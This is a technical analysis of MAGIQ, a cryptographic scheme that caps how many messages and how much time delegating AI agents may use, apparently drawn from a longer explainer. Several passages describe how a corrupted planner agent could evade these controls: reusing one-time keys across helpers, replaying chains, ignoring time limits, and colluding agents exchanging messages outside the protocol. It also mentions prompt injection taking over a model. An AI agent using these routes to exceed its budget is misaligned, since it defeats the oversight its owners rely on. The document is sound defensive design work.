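Besides proof of a message count, Avizheh and colleagues claim accountability as one of MAGIQ's security properties. They describe task messages as "publicly verifiably attributable to their sender agent" and, through that agent, to its user.

Suppose the planner asked the hotel agent for attack code in its third message. The hotel agent gives a judge the user's signature, the chain value 872, the text of the request, the tag and the session key, and everything matches. But because both agents hold the session key, the hotel agent could have written the request itself, attached 872 and calculated a valid tag.

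Chain values don't depend on what the messages say, so a random seed doesn't solve this. The planner would reveal 872 with its third message whether it asked for a room or for attack code. A one-time signature has to depend on the message it signs, so the value isn't one, although Avizheh and colleagues call it a "one-time signature/token". Rivest and Shamir mention that Robert Winternitz used similar chains to build real one-time signatures. In his method, the message's content determines how far along each chain the revealed value lies.

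MAGIQ's appendix formally defines accountability more narrowly than the public claim, as identifying a corrupted agent that makes a session abort by sending an invalid message or breaking its policy. The hotel agent can tell that an unauthorised sixth message came from the planner, since only the two of them have the session key. But it can't prove this to anyone else, because a sixth message has no valid chain value and the hotel agent could have produced the tag itself. The security proof may well be correct for the narrower definition, but it doesn't show that outsiders can attribute messages.

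The table shows what the hotel agent could prove to an outsider about the planner.

| Claim | With a random seed | With the seed formula as written |
|---|---|---|
| The planner's user authorised up to five messages in this session | Yes | Yes |
| The planner opened the session | Yes, from its own signature | Yes, from its own signature |
| The planner sent at least three messages | Yes | No |
| The planner made a particular request | No | No |
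| The planner tried to send a sixth message | No | No |

The planner is in a slightly worse position, because the hotel agent never signs a message with its own key. Software run by the hotel agent's owner signs the chain, and the rest of the session relies on tags. If the hotel agent quotes 180 euros and the hotel later charges 240, the planner can't prove the original quote with the session record.

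Proof of content requires the sender to sign the content. Signing every message would provide this, but it would give up the efficiency that led MAGIQ to use tags. It would also use up signing keys much faster, because each key in MAGIQ's signature scheme, XMSS, works only once. The agents could instead sign a hash of the whole conversation when the session closes, but a dishonest agent could refuse or disconnect first. For the travel planner, it would be more practical for both agents to sign the few messages that could lead to a dispute, such as a price quote, a booking or a cancellation, and for each to check the signature before acting on such a message.

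## Dividing one budget among many sub-sessions

The planner's 40 messages have to cover three conversations, but each helper sees only its own. The hotel agent can count the messages it receives, but not those the flight agent accepts. The planner has all three counts, but it may be corrupted. Avizheh and colleagues therefore require that each helper in MAGIQ be able to detect overspending from its own session alone, without learning what the planner has sent elsewhere or contacting the other helpers.

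This condition rules out a truly shared budget. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes two workers who lose contact while one unit remains in their common budget. Each sees one unit left and spends it, so together they spend two. When their records merge, the balance may show zero, as if only one unit had been spent. Neither worker can prevent this by being careful, because it sees the same thing whether or not the other has spent the unit. Workers who can't communicate can safely keep spending only if somebody has already divided the budget between them.

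### Why one long chain fails

A single hash chain of 40 values, whose end s₄₀ the user's software signs, would have the same weakness as the shorter chains if all three helpers shared it. If the links don't name a helper, a corrupted planner could use the same values with all three.

Suppose instead that each link includes the name of the helper it is for. The planner assigns the top 12 links to the flight agent, the next 7 to the hotel agent and the next 4 to the calendar agent. The hotel agent's first link leads from s₂₇ to s₂₈. To check that s₂₈ belongs to the signed chain, the hotel agent must hash 12 more times, using the flight agent's name and session number. The calendar agent must hash across 19 links that belong to other helpers. Each helper now needs the history of the chain, which grows with every message.

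The sessions also couldn't safely run at the same time. Anyone who has s₂₇ can calculate every value above it, so the hotel agent would learn the values that the planner hadn't yet shown the flight agent.

### The Merkle tree

MAGIQ instead uses several short chains, each for one helper. The user's software combines the ends of all the chains in a Merkle tree and signs only the root. Signing each chain separately would be just as secure but would take more signatures.

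With eight chains, the software hashes the end of each chain to get eight leaves, h₁ to h₈. It then hashes the leaves in pairs to get four values, hashes those in pairs to get two, and hashes the last two together to get the root. Changing any chain end would change the root.

To show that a chain belongs to the tree, the planner supplies the values that the helper needs to recalculate the root. This is a membership proof. For chain 4 the proof consists of h₃, h₁₋₂ (the hash that covers leaves 1 and 2) and h₅₋₈. The hotel agent calculates:

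h₄ = H(end of chain 4)

h₃₋₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄)

h₁₋₄ = H(h₁₋₂ ‖ h₃₋₄)

root = H(h₁₋₄ ‖ h₅₋₈)

If the result matches the signed root, chain 4 was in the tree when the user's software signed it. A planner that invented a ninth chain would need to find values that hash to the same root, which collision resistance prevents. Each SHA-256 value takes 32 bytes, so this proof takes 96 bytes. Doubling the number of chains adds only one hash to the proof.

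The idea of spreading one signature over several recipients comes from micropayments. A signed PayWord chain works with only one vendor. *PayTree* (Jutla and Yung, 2012), first presented in the 1990s, describes a signed tree that a buyer can use to pay any number of merchants. According to a USENIX workshop summary, also titled *PayTree*, the leaves are secret random values, and the buyer pays different merchants from different parts of the tree. An audience member objected that this flexibility takes more bandwidth and storage, and Jutla agreed.

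Using fewer signatures matters in MAGIQ because its users sign with XMSS keys, each of which can make only a limited number of signatures. The version that Avizheh and colleagues tested allows 65,536 signatures per key. A key therefore covers 65,536 trips at one signature each, but only 8,192 if the software signs eight chains separately per trip.

### MAGIQ's scheme for a fixed plan

The simpler of MAGIQ's two schemes requires the planner to decide which helpers it will contact before it contacts any of them. The user divides the total budget into m chains of length n:

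Q_total = m × n

For the trip, let m = 8 and n = 5, which gives 40. The user chooses both numbers when registering the planner, before anyone knows what the trip will involve. The rest happens once the planner has its task:

1. The planner works out that it needs the flight, hotel and calendar agents. It builds eight chains of five, with one helper's name and session number in every link of each chain.
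2. It sends the eight chain ends to the user's software, which builds the tree, signs the root together with the number 5, and returns the tree and the signature.
3. To open a session with the hotel agent, the planner sends the root, the user's signature, the last two values of a chain made for the hotel agent, and that chain's membership proof.
4. The hotel agent checks the signature, the proof and the last link of the chain. It sets its counter to 5 and counts down as it would in any other session.
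5. If the planner needs more than five messages, it presents another chain made for the hotel agent, with its own proof.

The total of 40 holds because the user's software counted the chains before it signed. The signature covers the root and the chain length of 5 but not the number of chains, and no helper checks the total. The software therefore has to refuse to sign a tree with nine leaves or a second tree for the same trip.

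The software doesn't control how the planner divides the total. It receives eight hashes, which don't reveal the helpers' names, so a corrupted planner could make all eight chains for the hotel agent. The hotel agent's owner may set a lower limit, but a traveller who wants to cap each helper's share would have to extend the protocol so that the software can check the names.

The checks in step 4 also allow a planner to reuse a chain. If the planner uses four of a chain's five values and then presents the same chain as new, the signature, proof and last link are all still valid, so the hotel agent resets its counter to 5. MAGIQ's final check of the seed could expose the reuse, because the seed includes a chain number. But a planner that always starts again before the last value never reaches that check, and could reuse the chain indefinitely. To prevent this, an implementation should require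 the hotel agent to remember which chain ends it has accepted.

Because every link contains a session number, a planner that builds chains in advance must choose these numbers before it speaks to the helpers. The helpers have no say in the numbers, so each one has to store old session numbers to protect itself against reuse.

### How long each chain should be

Suppose the flight agent needs 12 messages from the planner, the hotel agent 7 and the calendar agent 4, including the message that opens each session. With chains of five, the planner uses three chains for the flight agent, two for the hotel agent and one for the calendar agent. These six chains allow 30 messages, but the planner sends only 23, so 7 are wasted in partly used chains. The two remaining chains hold another 10 messages.

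The table compares this with other ways of dividing 40. The last column gives an upper limit when the number of chains isn't a power of two.

| Chain length (n) | Chains (m) | Chains used | Messages wasted in part-used chains | Messages in unused chains | Size of each proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 23 | 0 | 17 | 192 bytes |
| 4 | 10 | 6 | 1 | 16 | 128 bytes |
| 5 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 10 | 96 bytes |
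| 10 | 4 | 4 | 17 | 0 | 64 bytes |

With chains of ten, the planner uses two for flights and one each for the hotel and calendar, so no chain is left over. If the flight agent then needed a 21st message, the planner couldn't send it, even though 9 messages would remain in the hotel and calendar chains. Chains of 20 would not work, because there would be only two for three helpers.

Chains of one message waste nothing, but the planner must attach a proof to every message. For this trip the proofs would total about 4,400 bytes, compared with 576 for chains of five. Neither total is large compared with the other data that agents exchange, so proof size is a weak reason to prefer long chains. With chains of n messages, t helpers can waste at most t(n − 1) messages in partly used chains. For three helpers, that is 12 messages with chains of five and 27 with chains of ten.

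The message that opens a session contains no request, and the specification leaves unclear whether the first message on a later chain can contain one. If it can't, each chain of five messages delivers four requests, and the whole budget delivers 32. Chains of one message would then deliver no requests, because each message would only introduce its chain.

The planner also can't reassign unused chains to a different agent, because it had to name an agent in each one at the start. If it made both spare chains for the flight agent, the calendar agent can't have a sixth message even though ten remain. Zhu and Wang note the same problem in any budget divided in advance, where busy branches can't use the capacity assigned to idle ones.

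A small change to the tree would remove most of the waste. MAGIQ signs one length for all the chains, but each leaf could include its own chain's length. The user's software would add up the lengths and sign if the total was at most 40. The planner could then ask for one chain of 12, one of 7 and one of 4, and divide the other 17 messages into short spare chains. Each helper would check the length in its own leaf. The planner would still have to predict what each helper needs, but a poor prediction would waste fewer messages.

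### One-time signatures

Often the planner can't name its helpers in advance. For example, it may not know that the trip needs a visa until the flight agent tells it, and then it has to find a visa agent. MAGIQ's second scheme handles this with one-time signatures, a type of digital signature whose private key can safely sign only one message.

*Recommendation for Stateful Hash-Based Signature Schemes* (Cooper, Apon and colleagues, 2020), a US government standard, explains Winternitz's method, which signs each digit of a number, in practice a hash of the message, with a short hash chain. In a decimal version, the signer has one secret value per digit and publishes the result of hashing each secret nine times. To sign 42, the signer reveals the first secret hashed four times and the second hashed twice. The verifier hashes the first five more times and the second seven more, then checks that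 the results match the published values.

With this alone, anyone could hash both values once more and turn a signature on 42 into one on 53. To prevent this, the signer also signs a checksum, found by subtracting each digit from 9 and adding the results. The checksum is 5 + 7 = 12 for 42 and 4 + 6 = 10 for 53, so a forger would have to turn the signed 2 at the end of the checksum into a 0, which means reversing the hash.

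This protection fails if the signer uses the key twice:

| Number | Checksum | Times each of the four secrets is hashed |
|---|---|---|
| 42 (signed) | 12 | 4, 2, 1, 2 |
| 79 (signed with the same key) | 02 | 7, 9, 0, 2 |
| 55 (forged) | 08 | 5, 5, 0, 8 |

The forger needs both signatures. They get the first, second and fourth values by hashing the corresponding values from the first signature a few more times, and take the third directly from the second signature.

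The version used in XMSS works in base 16. A SHA-256 hash has 64 digits in that base and the checksum has three, so each signature contains 67 values of 32 bytes, or 2,144 bytes in all.

### MAGIQ's scheme for a changing plan

To handle a changing plan, Avizheh and colleagues propose signing once at the start. The planner could instead send new chain ends to the user's software whenever it finds another helper, and the software would then update the tree and sign it again. They reject this because it requires too many exchanges with the user's side.

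The user's software creates m one-time key pairs and builds the Merkle tree from the public keys rather than from chain ends. It signs the root and the chain length, then gives the planner the tree and all the private keys. When the planner finds a helper, it builds a chain with that helper's name and signs the chain's end with one of the private keys. The helper receives the one-time signature, the public key and its membership proof, the root, the user's signature, and the last two values of the chain. It checks both signatures, the proof and the last link, then starts counting from n.

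XMSS is a tree of one-time keys whose root is the long-term public key. In effect, the user gives the planner a signing key that should work only eight times.

Suppose an attacker controls the planner and uses key 3 to sign one chain for the flight agent and a different chain for the hotel agent. Both helpers find a valid user signature, a valid one-time signature, a valid proof and a correct last link, so each allows five messages. The planner can do this with all eight keys and all three helpers. Each helper then accepts 8 × 5 = 40 messages, so together they accept 120 on a budget of 40. Ten helpers would accept 400.

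All the helpers in this attack are honest. A helper that keeps a record can detect when the planner shows it the same key twice, but can't detect that the planner has shown the key to another helper. This is the situation Zhu and Wang describe, with a one-time key as the shared unit. The fixed plan avoids it because each chain already names its helper when the user's software signs it.

### What "secure state management" has to carry

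Avizheh and colleagues address key reuse by assuming secure state management, meaning that something reliably records which keys the planner has used and stops it from using one again. For the changing plan, only this safeguard enforces the total, because the signatures limit each helper to 40 messages but don't limit how many the helpers send altogether.

The assumption is hard to reconcile with the paper's attacker, who learns a corrupted agent's secret keys and internal state and can make it depart from the protocol in any way. The attacker can also run copies of the agent that share its keys. If the planner holds both the private keys and the record of which ones it has used, an attacker who corrupts the planner can ignore the record.

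In the formal model of the changing plan, a trusted counter tracks the total, and a corrupted planner can't alter the counter. A planner that sent 120 messages in the real protocol would therefore do something the model forbids. Avizheh and colleagues leave the full security proof for this case to a longer version of the paper. For that proof to work, the protocol will need either to keep the keys from the planner or to add a check that the helpers can make.

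An honest planner can also reuse a key by accident. *Hash-based Signatures* (Wiggers, 2026), a draft guide to managing such keys, warns about copied virtual machines and restored backups. If the planner crashes after using key 3 and restarts from an older backup, it may use key 3 again. The guide therefore requires the signer to record each use permanently, in a way that survives crashes and power cuts, before releasing the signature. It also recommends dedicated hardware, and notes that anyone who checks a signature has to trust the signer not to have reused the key.

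There are several ways to make the total hold without trusting the planner.

A hardware module could hold the keys, sign once with each, and never release them. Cooper and colleagues require US federal users of these schemes to generate keys and signatures in modules that can't export keys, even in encrypted form. MAGIQ has the user hand the private keys to the planner, which such a module would prevent. The module would have to create the keys itself and pass only the public keys to the user's software, which would sign them.

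The helpers could instead check a shared list of used keys. *Simple Payment Systems with Unlinkability* (Decentralized Thoughts, 2026) describes a bank that keeps no account balances, only a set of spent keys, and refuses any key in that set. In MAGIQ, the Provider could keep such a list, since the planner already contacts it before every session. The Provider would then have to record each new chain as well as each new session, and it would learn more about how much the agents communicate.

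Checking afterwards is easier but only detects that the planner has exceeded the budget. Wiggers points out that anyone who sees all the signatures can easily spot a repeated key. The helpers could send the traveller's software the keys they received, and two chains signed with key 3 would reveal the reuse. By then, the planner would already have sent the messages.

For the travel planner, the approach that Avizheh and colleagues reject seems best. The user's software signs each new chain on request and subtracts its length from 40. This doesn't need a tree, each chain can be exactly the right length, and a corrupted planner can't exceed the total. The software has to stay available throughout the trip, but MAGIQ already requires that for ordinary two-agent sessions, and three helpers need only a few extra signatures. The one-time keys make more sense for a planner that has to work while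 the user's software is offline, provided that a hardware module protects the keys.

### When a helper delegates further

MAGIQ's formal model stops at one hop, so neither scheme counts the messages that a helper sends to other agents.

Further delegation is likely to be common. In *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a benchmark of accounting work, Claude Fable 5 started sub-agents in 89% of its runs, with an average of 4.9 per task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in about one run in eight. The models that delegated most did not gain more from it, so the paper attributes heavy delegation to the models' preferences. These sub-agents all worked for one user, so the figures are only indirect evidence about other companies' helpers.

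If each of the three helpers has its own budget of 40 messages, they can send 120 between them on top of the planner's 40. The trip could therefore generate 160 messages, even though the traveller set a budget of 40.

The outcome could be much worse if the helpers' software treats every request as a new task. The planner uses three of its 23 messages to open sessions and the other 20 to make requests. Each request could then start a new budget of 40 messages, allowing 800 more in total.

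### What an inherited budget would require

For the traveller's 40 to cover the whole tree of agents, each agent would have to draw on the budget of the one that called it. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves that a total holds at every level if each agent follows one rule:

own spending + sum of the budgets given to others ≤ own budget

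The proof starts at the bottom of the tree. An agent that delegates to nobody stays within its budget. The agent above it uses some budget itself, and the branches below use at most the budgets it gave them. By the rule, the total for its whole branch is therefore within its own budget. The same step applies at each level up to the top.

An agent's own messages must count toward its limit, along with the budgets it gives away. Otherwise, the planner could give away its full budget of 40 and also send 40 messages itself, for a total of 80. If it needs 23 messages for its own conversations, it can pass on at most 17. The hotel agent might receive 7 of those, send 4 messages to a payment agent, and let the payment agent send 3.

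Whatever the hotel agent receives must be subtracted from the planner's balance in the same step, because lowering the limit at each level is not enough. *Bounded Agents* requires ceilings to shrink along a chain of delegation, but a planner with 40 messages could still give each of its three helpers a ceiling of 39, and together they could send 117. Zhu and Wang argue more generally that two agents can hold copies of the same narrow permission, but only one should be able to spend the last unit.

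Returning unused messages is also risky. In Zhu and Wang's example, a coordinator is allowed two payments and assigns one to each of two workers. Worker B makes its payment. Worker A sends its own, but the reply gets lost, so the coordinator assumes that A has failed and takes its unit back. B then spends that unit too, A's original payment goes through late, and the total is three. Waiting longer doesn't solve this, because the coordinator can't distinguish a failed payment from a delayed one. Zhu and Wang's protocol keeps the unit charged until trustworthy evidence shows what happened, and if no evidence ever arrives, the unit is lost. The planner may likewise be unable to reclaim messages it gave to a hotel agent that stops responding.

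Dividing a budget is also harder when two branches use the same agent. The flight and hotel agents, for example, might each pass a budget of 3 messages to the same payment agent. The payment agent may send 6 messages if those allowances came from separate parts of the traveller's 40, but only 3 if both are copies of one allowance. It therefore has to track where each allowance came from as well as its size.

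Zhu and Wang prove that their protocol stays within the total budget despite crashes, lost messages and repeated requests, and it did so in their tests with two processes that crashed at chosen moments. The proof assumes that every protected action passes through a trusted gateway. A company could build one for its own agents, but the flight, hotel and payment agents in the example share no gateway.

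Without a gateway, the payment agent would need to check the inherited budget from signatures, which can be done by stacking trees. Cooper and colleagues describe two-level signature schemes in which the one-time keys of an upper tree sign the roots of lower trees. The planner could sign the root of a small tree that the hotel agent had built, and the payment agent would check both levels back to the traveller's signature.

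MAGIQ's signed statement would also have to limit the number of usable leaves in the hotel agent's tree, because no trusted party counts them as the user's software does when it builds the planner's tree. The planner's signature could set this limit by fixing the length of every membership proof. If each proof must contain exactly two hashes, the tree has at most four usable leaves, and with chains of one message the hotel agent can pass on at most four messages. A corrupted planner could still sign two lower trees with one key, so secure state management would again be needed at every level where an agent holds such keys.

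Even this wouldn't bind a hotel agent that uses its own budget instead. Its owner can sign a chain for the payment agent that isn't linked to the trip. To prevent this, the payment agent would have to refuse requests that don't identify the task they belong to, and even then the hotel agent could describe its request as the start of a new task. The traveller can enforce an inherited budget among their own agents, but needs an agreement with the other companies to extend it to their agents.

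## Limiting time

To enforce a time budget (Δ), Avizheh and colleagues have each agent calculate its own expiry time when a session opens:

expiry = current time + Δ

Suppose the planner allows 25 minutes for a session with the hotel agent, the hotel agent's owner allows 10, and the session opens at 14:00. The planner records 14:25 as its deadline, and the hotel agent records 14:10. The hotel agent checks its clock before answering each request. After 14:10, it returns a session-expired message and closes the connection. An orchestrator such as the planner also checks its total time before each new request.

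The hotel agent checks the time when a request arrives, so a request at 14:09 could keep it working until 14:20. MAGIQ's formal model checks the clock again when the reply comes back, and an implementation should do the same.

A revealed hash-chain value shows that a message has used part of the budget, but the passing of time leaves nothing that anyone can verify. Avizheh and colleagues therefore leave time out of their cryptographic guarantees and assume that agents can read a trusted, sufficiently synchronised network clock. If the planner sends a request at 14:12, the hotel agent can refuse it but can't prove to an outsider when it arrived.

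### When an agent ignores the clock

If both agents are honest, the session ends at the earlier of the two expiry times. If one is corrupted, only the honest agent's limit applies.

| Corrupted agents | Session ends by |
|---|---|
| Neither | 14:10 |
| The planner | 14:10 |
| The hotel agent | 14:25 |
| Both | No limit |

A corrupted agent can write any time limit, because each agent writes its own limit into its first message and the user's software doesn't sign it. The software does sign the number of messages, so the smaller message budget holds even when one agent is corrupted.

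This omission also weakens the limit on the whole trip. Suppose an attacker controls the planner, which first contacts the calendar agent at 15:00, half an hour after the traveller's budget has run out. The traveller's signature, the membership proof and the hash chain are all still valid, and the calendar agent cannot check when the trip began, so it starts a new session with a new expiry time. The Provider's authorisation contains a one-time number but no expiry date, so the planner could collect authorisations now and use them next month.

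PayWord's signed commitments included a date, and MAGIQ could add one. The traveller's software would sign "valid until 14:30" along with the message budget, and every honest helper would refuse the planner's chains after that time. A deadline would also let the helpers delete their records of used session numbers and chain ends, which they otherwise have to keep indefinitely to prevent reuse.

Even a signed deadline can't stop a corrupted agent from working past it. After 14:30, a corrupted planner could still run its language model, use its tools and exchange any number of messages with other corrupted agents. To stop that, the owner would have to shut down the program or cut off its access to the model and tools.

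### Half an hour for three helpers

If the trip starts at 14:00, every session has to end by 14:30. The planner could contact its helpers one after another:

| Helper | Session opens | Limit | Session expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 14:00 | 12 minutes | 14:12 |
| Hotel | 14:12 | 10 minutes | 14:22 |
| Calendar | 14:22 | 7 minutes | 14:29 |

Delays reduce the time left for later helpers. If the planner doesn't reach the calendar agent until 14:25, a seven-minute session would last until 14:32, past the total time limit of 14:30. MAGIQ's formal model aborts in this case because each session has to expire before the total time limit. It would be more useful for the planner to shorten the session to just under five minutes.

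The planner could instead open three 25-minute sessions at 14:00, so that a helper that stalls would delay only its own part of the work. In the first plan, a malicious flight agent could hold up the other two for 12 minutes by answering slowly. But the planner can't always run the sessions at the same time, since it may need the flight dates before it can ask about hotels.

Half an hour is generous if the agents never have to wait for a person. In tests by Avizheh and colleagues with one orchestrator and two helpers, whole tasks took between 12 and 68 seconds. But the traveller might need most of the half hour to approve a fare.

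### Why messages and time both need a limit

With 40 messages and 30 minutes, the planner reaches both limits together if it sends one message every 45 seconds. It runs out of messages first if it sends them faster, and out of time first if it sends them more slowly.

A time limit alone would allow far more than 40 messages. The calendar agents that Syros and colleagues tested took about 51 seconds to send five messages each. At that pace, the planner could send about 175 messages in half an hour. An attacker could send messages much faster by replacing the planner's language model with a script. If a helper can look up each answer in a tenth of a second, the script could make 18,000 requests in half an hour.

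A message limit alone would let a corrupted planner spread its 40 messages over 40 days, and one message a day is hard to notice among ordinary traffic. The attacker could also wait for a better opportunity, such as the traveller adding a payment card to their hotel account.

### A clock that is two minutes off

A constant clock error has little effect in MAGIQ, because each agent measures its limit on its own clock. Suppose the hotel agent's clock is two minutes fast and a ten-minute session opens at 14:12. The agent reads 14:14 and sets the expiry to 14:24. When its clock reaches 14:24, the correct time is 14:22, so the session has lasted ten minutes. SAGA's tokens have the same advantage, because the receiving agent both writes the expiry time and checks it.

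MAGIQ's specification requires the planner to compare the hotel agent's expiry time with its own clock when the first reply arrives. It isn't clear how the planner would do this, because the reply contains the length of the hotel agent's limit but not its expiry time. If the planner could make the comparison, it would probably reject an honest hotel agent whose clock was two minutes fast.

An error that changes during a session matters more. If a time server corrects the hotel agent's clock by setting it back two minutes halfway through the session, the expiry stays at 14:24, so the session lasts 12 minutes. An attacker who could keep setting the clock back could keep the session open indefinitely. Agents should therefore measure time limits with the separate timer that most operating systems provide, which counts up from when the computer starts and never goes back. If the computer restarts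 during a session, the safest response is to end the session.

A signed deadline is more sensitive to clock errors, because all the agents have to agree on when 14:30 is. A helper whose clock is two minutes slow would accept requests until 14:32, and one whose clock is two minutes fast would refuse them from 14:28. The traveller could sign a deadline of 14:28 so that the slow helper stops by 14:30, but the fast one would then stop at 14:26. Helpers should also keep their records for a few minutes after the deadline, in case a correction sets their clocks back and makes a used chain look valid again.

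### Authenticated time

Most computers set their clocks using the Network Time Protocol (NTP), usually without protection. According to Trifecta Tech Foundation's *NTS Pool*, a device wouldn't detect a manipulated timestamp. MAGIQ assumes an attacker who controls the network, so unprotected NTP can't serve as its trusted clock.

Network Time Security (NTS) adds authentication to NTP. The device connects to a key server over TLS, checks the server's certificate and gets secret keys. It then uses those keys to verify that each time message came from the right server and that nobody changed it on the way.

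NTS became a standard in 2020 but is still uncommon. In *Securing time with NTS*, a conference talk in early 2026, Nijveld said that NTS had seen "very little adoption so far", partly because there was no good default source that anyone could use. Meta has since added NTS to its public time service (Obleukhov, 2026, *NTS*). *NTS extensions for enabling pools* (Venhoek, Nijveld and Schoolderman, 2026) proposes a key server that would spread ordinary NTS clients across many time servers, but the proposal is still an experimental draft. An owner can get authenticated time now, but will probably have to set it up deliberately.

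Ladd and Dansarie (2026), in *Roughtime*, point out two gaps in NTS. A device needs to know roughly what time it is to check the key server's certificate, so a device with no idea of the time can't get started. NTS also can't show whether the time server itself is wrong. Their protocol, Roughtime, addresses both problems:

1. The device starts with a list of servers and their long-term public keys, so it doesn't need to check a dated certificate.
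2. It sends a random number to the first server. The server signs a reply that depends on this number and contains the time and a margin of error. The server couldn't have prepared the reply in advance, because it didn't know the number.
3. The device hashes the whole reply together with a new random number and sends the result to the second server. The second reply must therefore have come after the first.
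4. It continues in this way through at least three servers run by different organisations, then repeats the sequence in the same order.

For any two replies, the earliest time allowed by the first must not be later than the latest time allowed by the second. Suppose server A reports 14:00:00 and server B then reports 13:50:00, each with a margin of three seconds. By A's reply, the time was at least 13:59:57, but by B's later reply, it was at most 13:50:03. One of the servers must be wrong, and anyone can verify this from the signed replies.

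If B reports 14:10:00 instead, the check passes, because ten minutes could have gone by between the replies. The second round exposes the error, because A reports 14:00:01, which means the time is 14:00:04 at the latest, but B's earlier reply put the time at 14:09:57 or later. The proof doesn't show which server is wrong, so the device also needs to compare them with a third.

Roughtime is less precise than NTP. McDonald (2026), in *Document Action*, describes it as accurate to within about ten seconds, which is less than 1% of a 30-minute budget. Roughtime can also help a device reject false NTP corrections. If a computer's clock drifts by at most 50 microseconds per second, it drifts by at most about four seconds a day and would take about four weeks to drift by two minutes. An agent that checked Roughtime yesterday should therefore reject a two-minute NTP correction today.

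The IESG, the group that approves internet standards, approved Roughtime for publication as an experimental protocol in March 2026. McDonald notes that cloud providers already use it widely. The specification leaves open who maintains the list of trusted servers and who decides when to remove one. Roughtime's signatures also aren't secure against quantum computers, although MAGIQ is designed to be. An attacker with a powerful enough quantum computer could forge the time an agent receives, even if they couldn't forge the agent's messages.

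### Letting credentials expire

An owner who discovers that an agent is compromised can revoke its credentials, but every agent that accepts them has to be notified. An attacker who controls the network may be able to block the notice. Short-lived credentials avoid this problem because they stop working unless somebody renews them.

SAGA uses both methods. Once an owner blocks or deactivates the planner, the planner can get no more one-time keys from the Provider. But the hotel agent checks tokens against its own records without asking the Provider. Unless somebody also tells the hotel agent, the planner can keep using a token it already has until the token expires or runs out of requests. With a 30-minute token, the planner could keep access for up to 30 minutes, or 15 on average if the block comes at a random moment. Syros and colleagues state that blocking or deactivating the planner also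 ends the use of its existing tokens, but their protocol does not ensure this.

A one-minute token would nearly remove this delay, but it wouldn't help anyone notice the attack sooner. If detection takes a day, the shorter token reduces the maximum exposure only from 24 hours and 30 minutes to 24 hours and 1 minute. An agent in constant use would also need 1,440 tokens a day instead of 48, and a Provider outage of a few minutes could interrupt an honest planner in the middle of a booking. Very short lifetimes are therefore most useful when software detects abuse and blocks the agent automatically.

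Long-lived credentials that can't be revoked are much riskier. Domain Brief's *Zwei neue RFCs sichern Routing-Datenbanken und RPKI-Zertifikate besser ab* describes an example from internet routing, where nobody could revoke old versions of the top-level certificates and some were valid for up to 100 years. An attacker could present an old certificate in place of the current one. A standard published in November 2026 now requires software to prefer the most recently issued certificate.

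Expiry dates also protect only agents that know the correct time. Roughtime servers sign with temporary keys so the long-term key can stay off machines exposed to the internet. Ladd and Dansarie warn that someone who steals a temporary key after it expires can still sign false times that fall within the period when the key was valid. A device that doesn't know the date could accept them, so it has to compare the times from several servers.

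## Working out who must be honest

The ten-message limit holds because the hotel agent's software follows the protocol and refuses an eleventh message. MAGIQ's other limits also depend on the honesty of an agent, its owner, the authority that issues certificates or the Provider. An owner who relies on a budget needs to know which limits would still hold if a given party cheated.

### When at least one agent is honest

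Suppose the traveller lets the planner send 10 messages to the hotel agent, whose owner lets it send only 6. If an attacker takes over the planner, the hotel agent still checks every chain value and stops after sending 6 messages. If an attacker takes over the hotel agent, the planner accepts no messages after the sixth, because the hotel agent has no seventh chain value. Avizheh and colleagues conclude that the smaller message budget holds in both cases.

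An agent is honest in this sense if its program follows the protocol, even if its language model misbehaves. A prompt injection might cause the planner's model to attempt a hundred malicious requests, but if the harness builds the chain and sends the messages, the harness will still stop at 10 messages. The planner counts as corrupted only if the attacker controls the harness or gets the planner's keys. That may not be difficult if the model can run commands on the machine that stores the keys.

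### When both agents are corrupted

Avizheh and colleagues give no guarantee if both agents are corrupted. The planner can then send its next message without a chain value, and the hotel agent can accept it.

A scheme that relies on the recipient to check the count can't stop a corrupted sender and a corrupted recipient from exceeding the limit together. An honest recipient can use a signature or chain value to decide whether to refuse a message, but a corrupted recipient can skip that check. Stronger cryptography doesn't help, because the two agents can exceed the limit without breaking any. They can also communicate outside the protocol, through any other service that both can reach.

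In MAGIQ's attacker model, a single attacker coordinates all the corrupted agents, which may share their secret keys and internal state. The budget limits only what they can send to honest agents.

This greatly limits how well a budget can restrain agents acting together. If two hotel agents have honest harnesses and only their models try to fix prices, the harnesses can enforce a limit. If the harnesses also collude, enforcing the limit requires a third party, such as a gateway, that can block messages between the agents and that they cannot bypass.

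A budget can still protect the honest agents in a mixed group. Suppose an attacker controls the planner and the flight agent, but not the hotel and calendar agents. The two corrupted agents can exchange thousands of messages with each other. Under MAGIQ's fixed plan, the hotel and calendar agents still accept at most 40 messages in total, provided they remember which chains the planner has already used. The proof for composed sessions covers only the cases where every agent is honest, where only the orchestrator is corrupted, and where all the helpers are corrupted, so it doesn't apply to this combination.

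*Breaking the Secret* (2026) instead tries to prevent collusion among embodied agents, such as robots, by making it profitable for an agent to report its partner. An agent that makes a report pays a deposit, which it loses if the report is false. In the paper's experiments, colluding gave agents a clear advantage without this scheme, but reporting became their best choice once the scheme was added. The scheme could work on two hotel agents that each want the most profit for their own company, but not on two agents controlled by one attacker, who gains nothing when one reports the other.

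### What the security proof shows

Avizheh and colleagues prove MAGIQ secure in the universal composability framework, which Ran Canetti introduced in 2001. The proof compares the real protocol with an ideal system in which an incorruptible referee carries every message. The referee checks that the two agents are allowed to talk, counts their messages, reads the clock and ends the session when a budget runs out.

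An imaginary observer then tries to tell which of the two systems is running. The observer chooses the tasks, sees what the honest agents output and works with the attacker. If the real protocol let a corrupted planner send a message that the referee would refuse, the observer could use this to tell the systems apart. A protocol passes if no efficient observer can distinguish the systems with more than a negligible advantage over guessing.

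To show this, the proof constructs a simulator, a program that stands between the attacker and the ideal system. When the corrupted planner sends a message, the simulator checks the signatures, the tag and the chain value, just as an honest hotel agent would. If any is invalid, it tells the referee to abort. It also produces replies that look like the hotel agent's. If such a simulator exists for every attacker, no attacker can achieve more against the real protocol than against the referee.

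"Composability" means the result still holds when the protocol runs alongside other protocols or copies of itself. The travel planner needs this because it may have three sessions open at once.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The attacker chooses which agents to corrupt before the protocol starts. An injection that takes over the planner halfway through a session is outside the proof. The message limit should still hold, because the attacker gets only the unused chain values and can't sign new ones, but the theorem doesn't establish this.
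- The hash function behaves like a random oracle, an idealisation that is common in such proofs.
- Nobody can forge signatures, even with a quantum computer.
- Users, the certificate authority and the clock are trustworthy, and the Provider follows the protocol.

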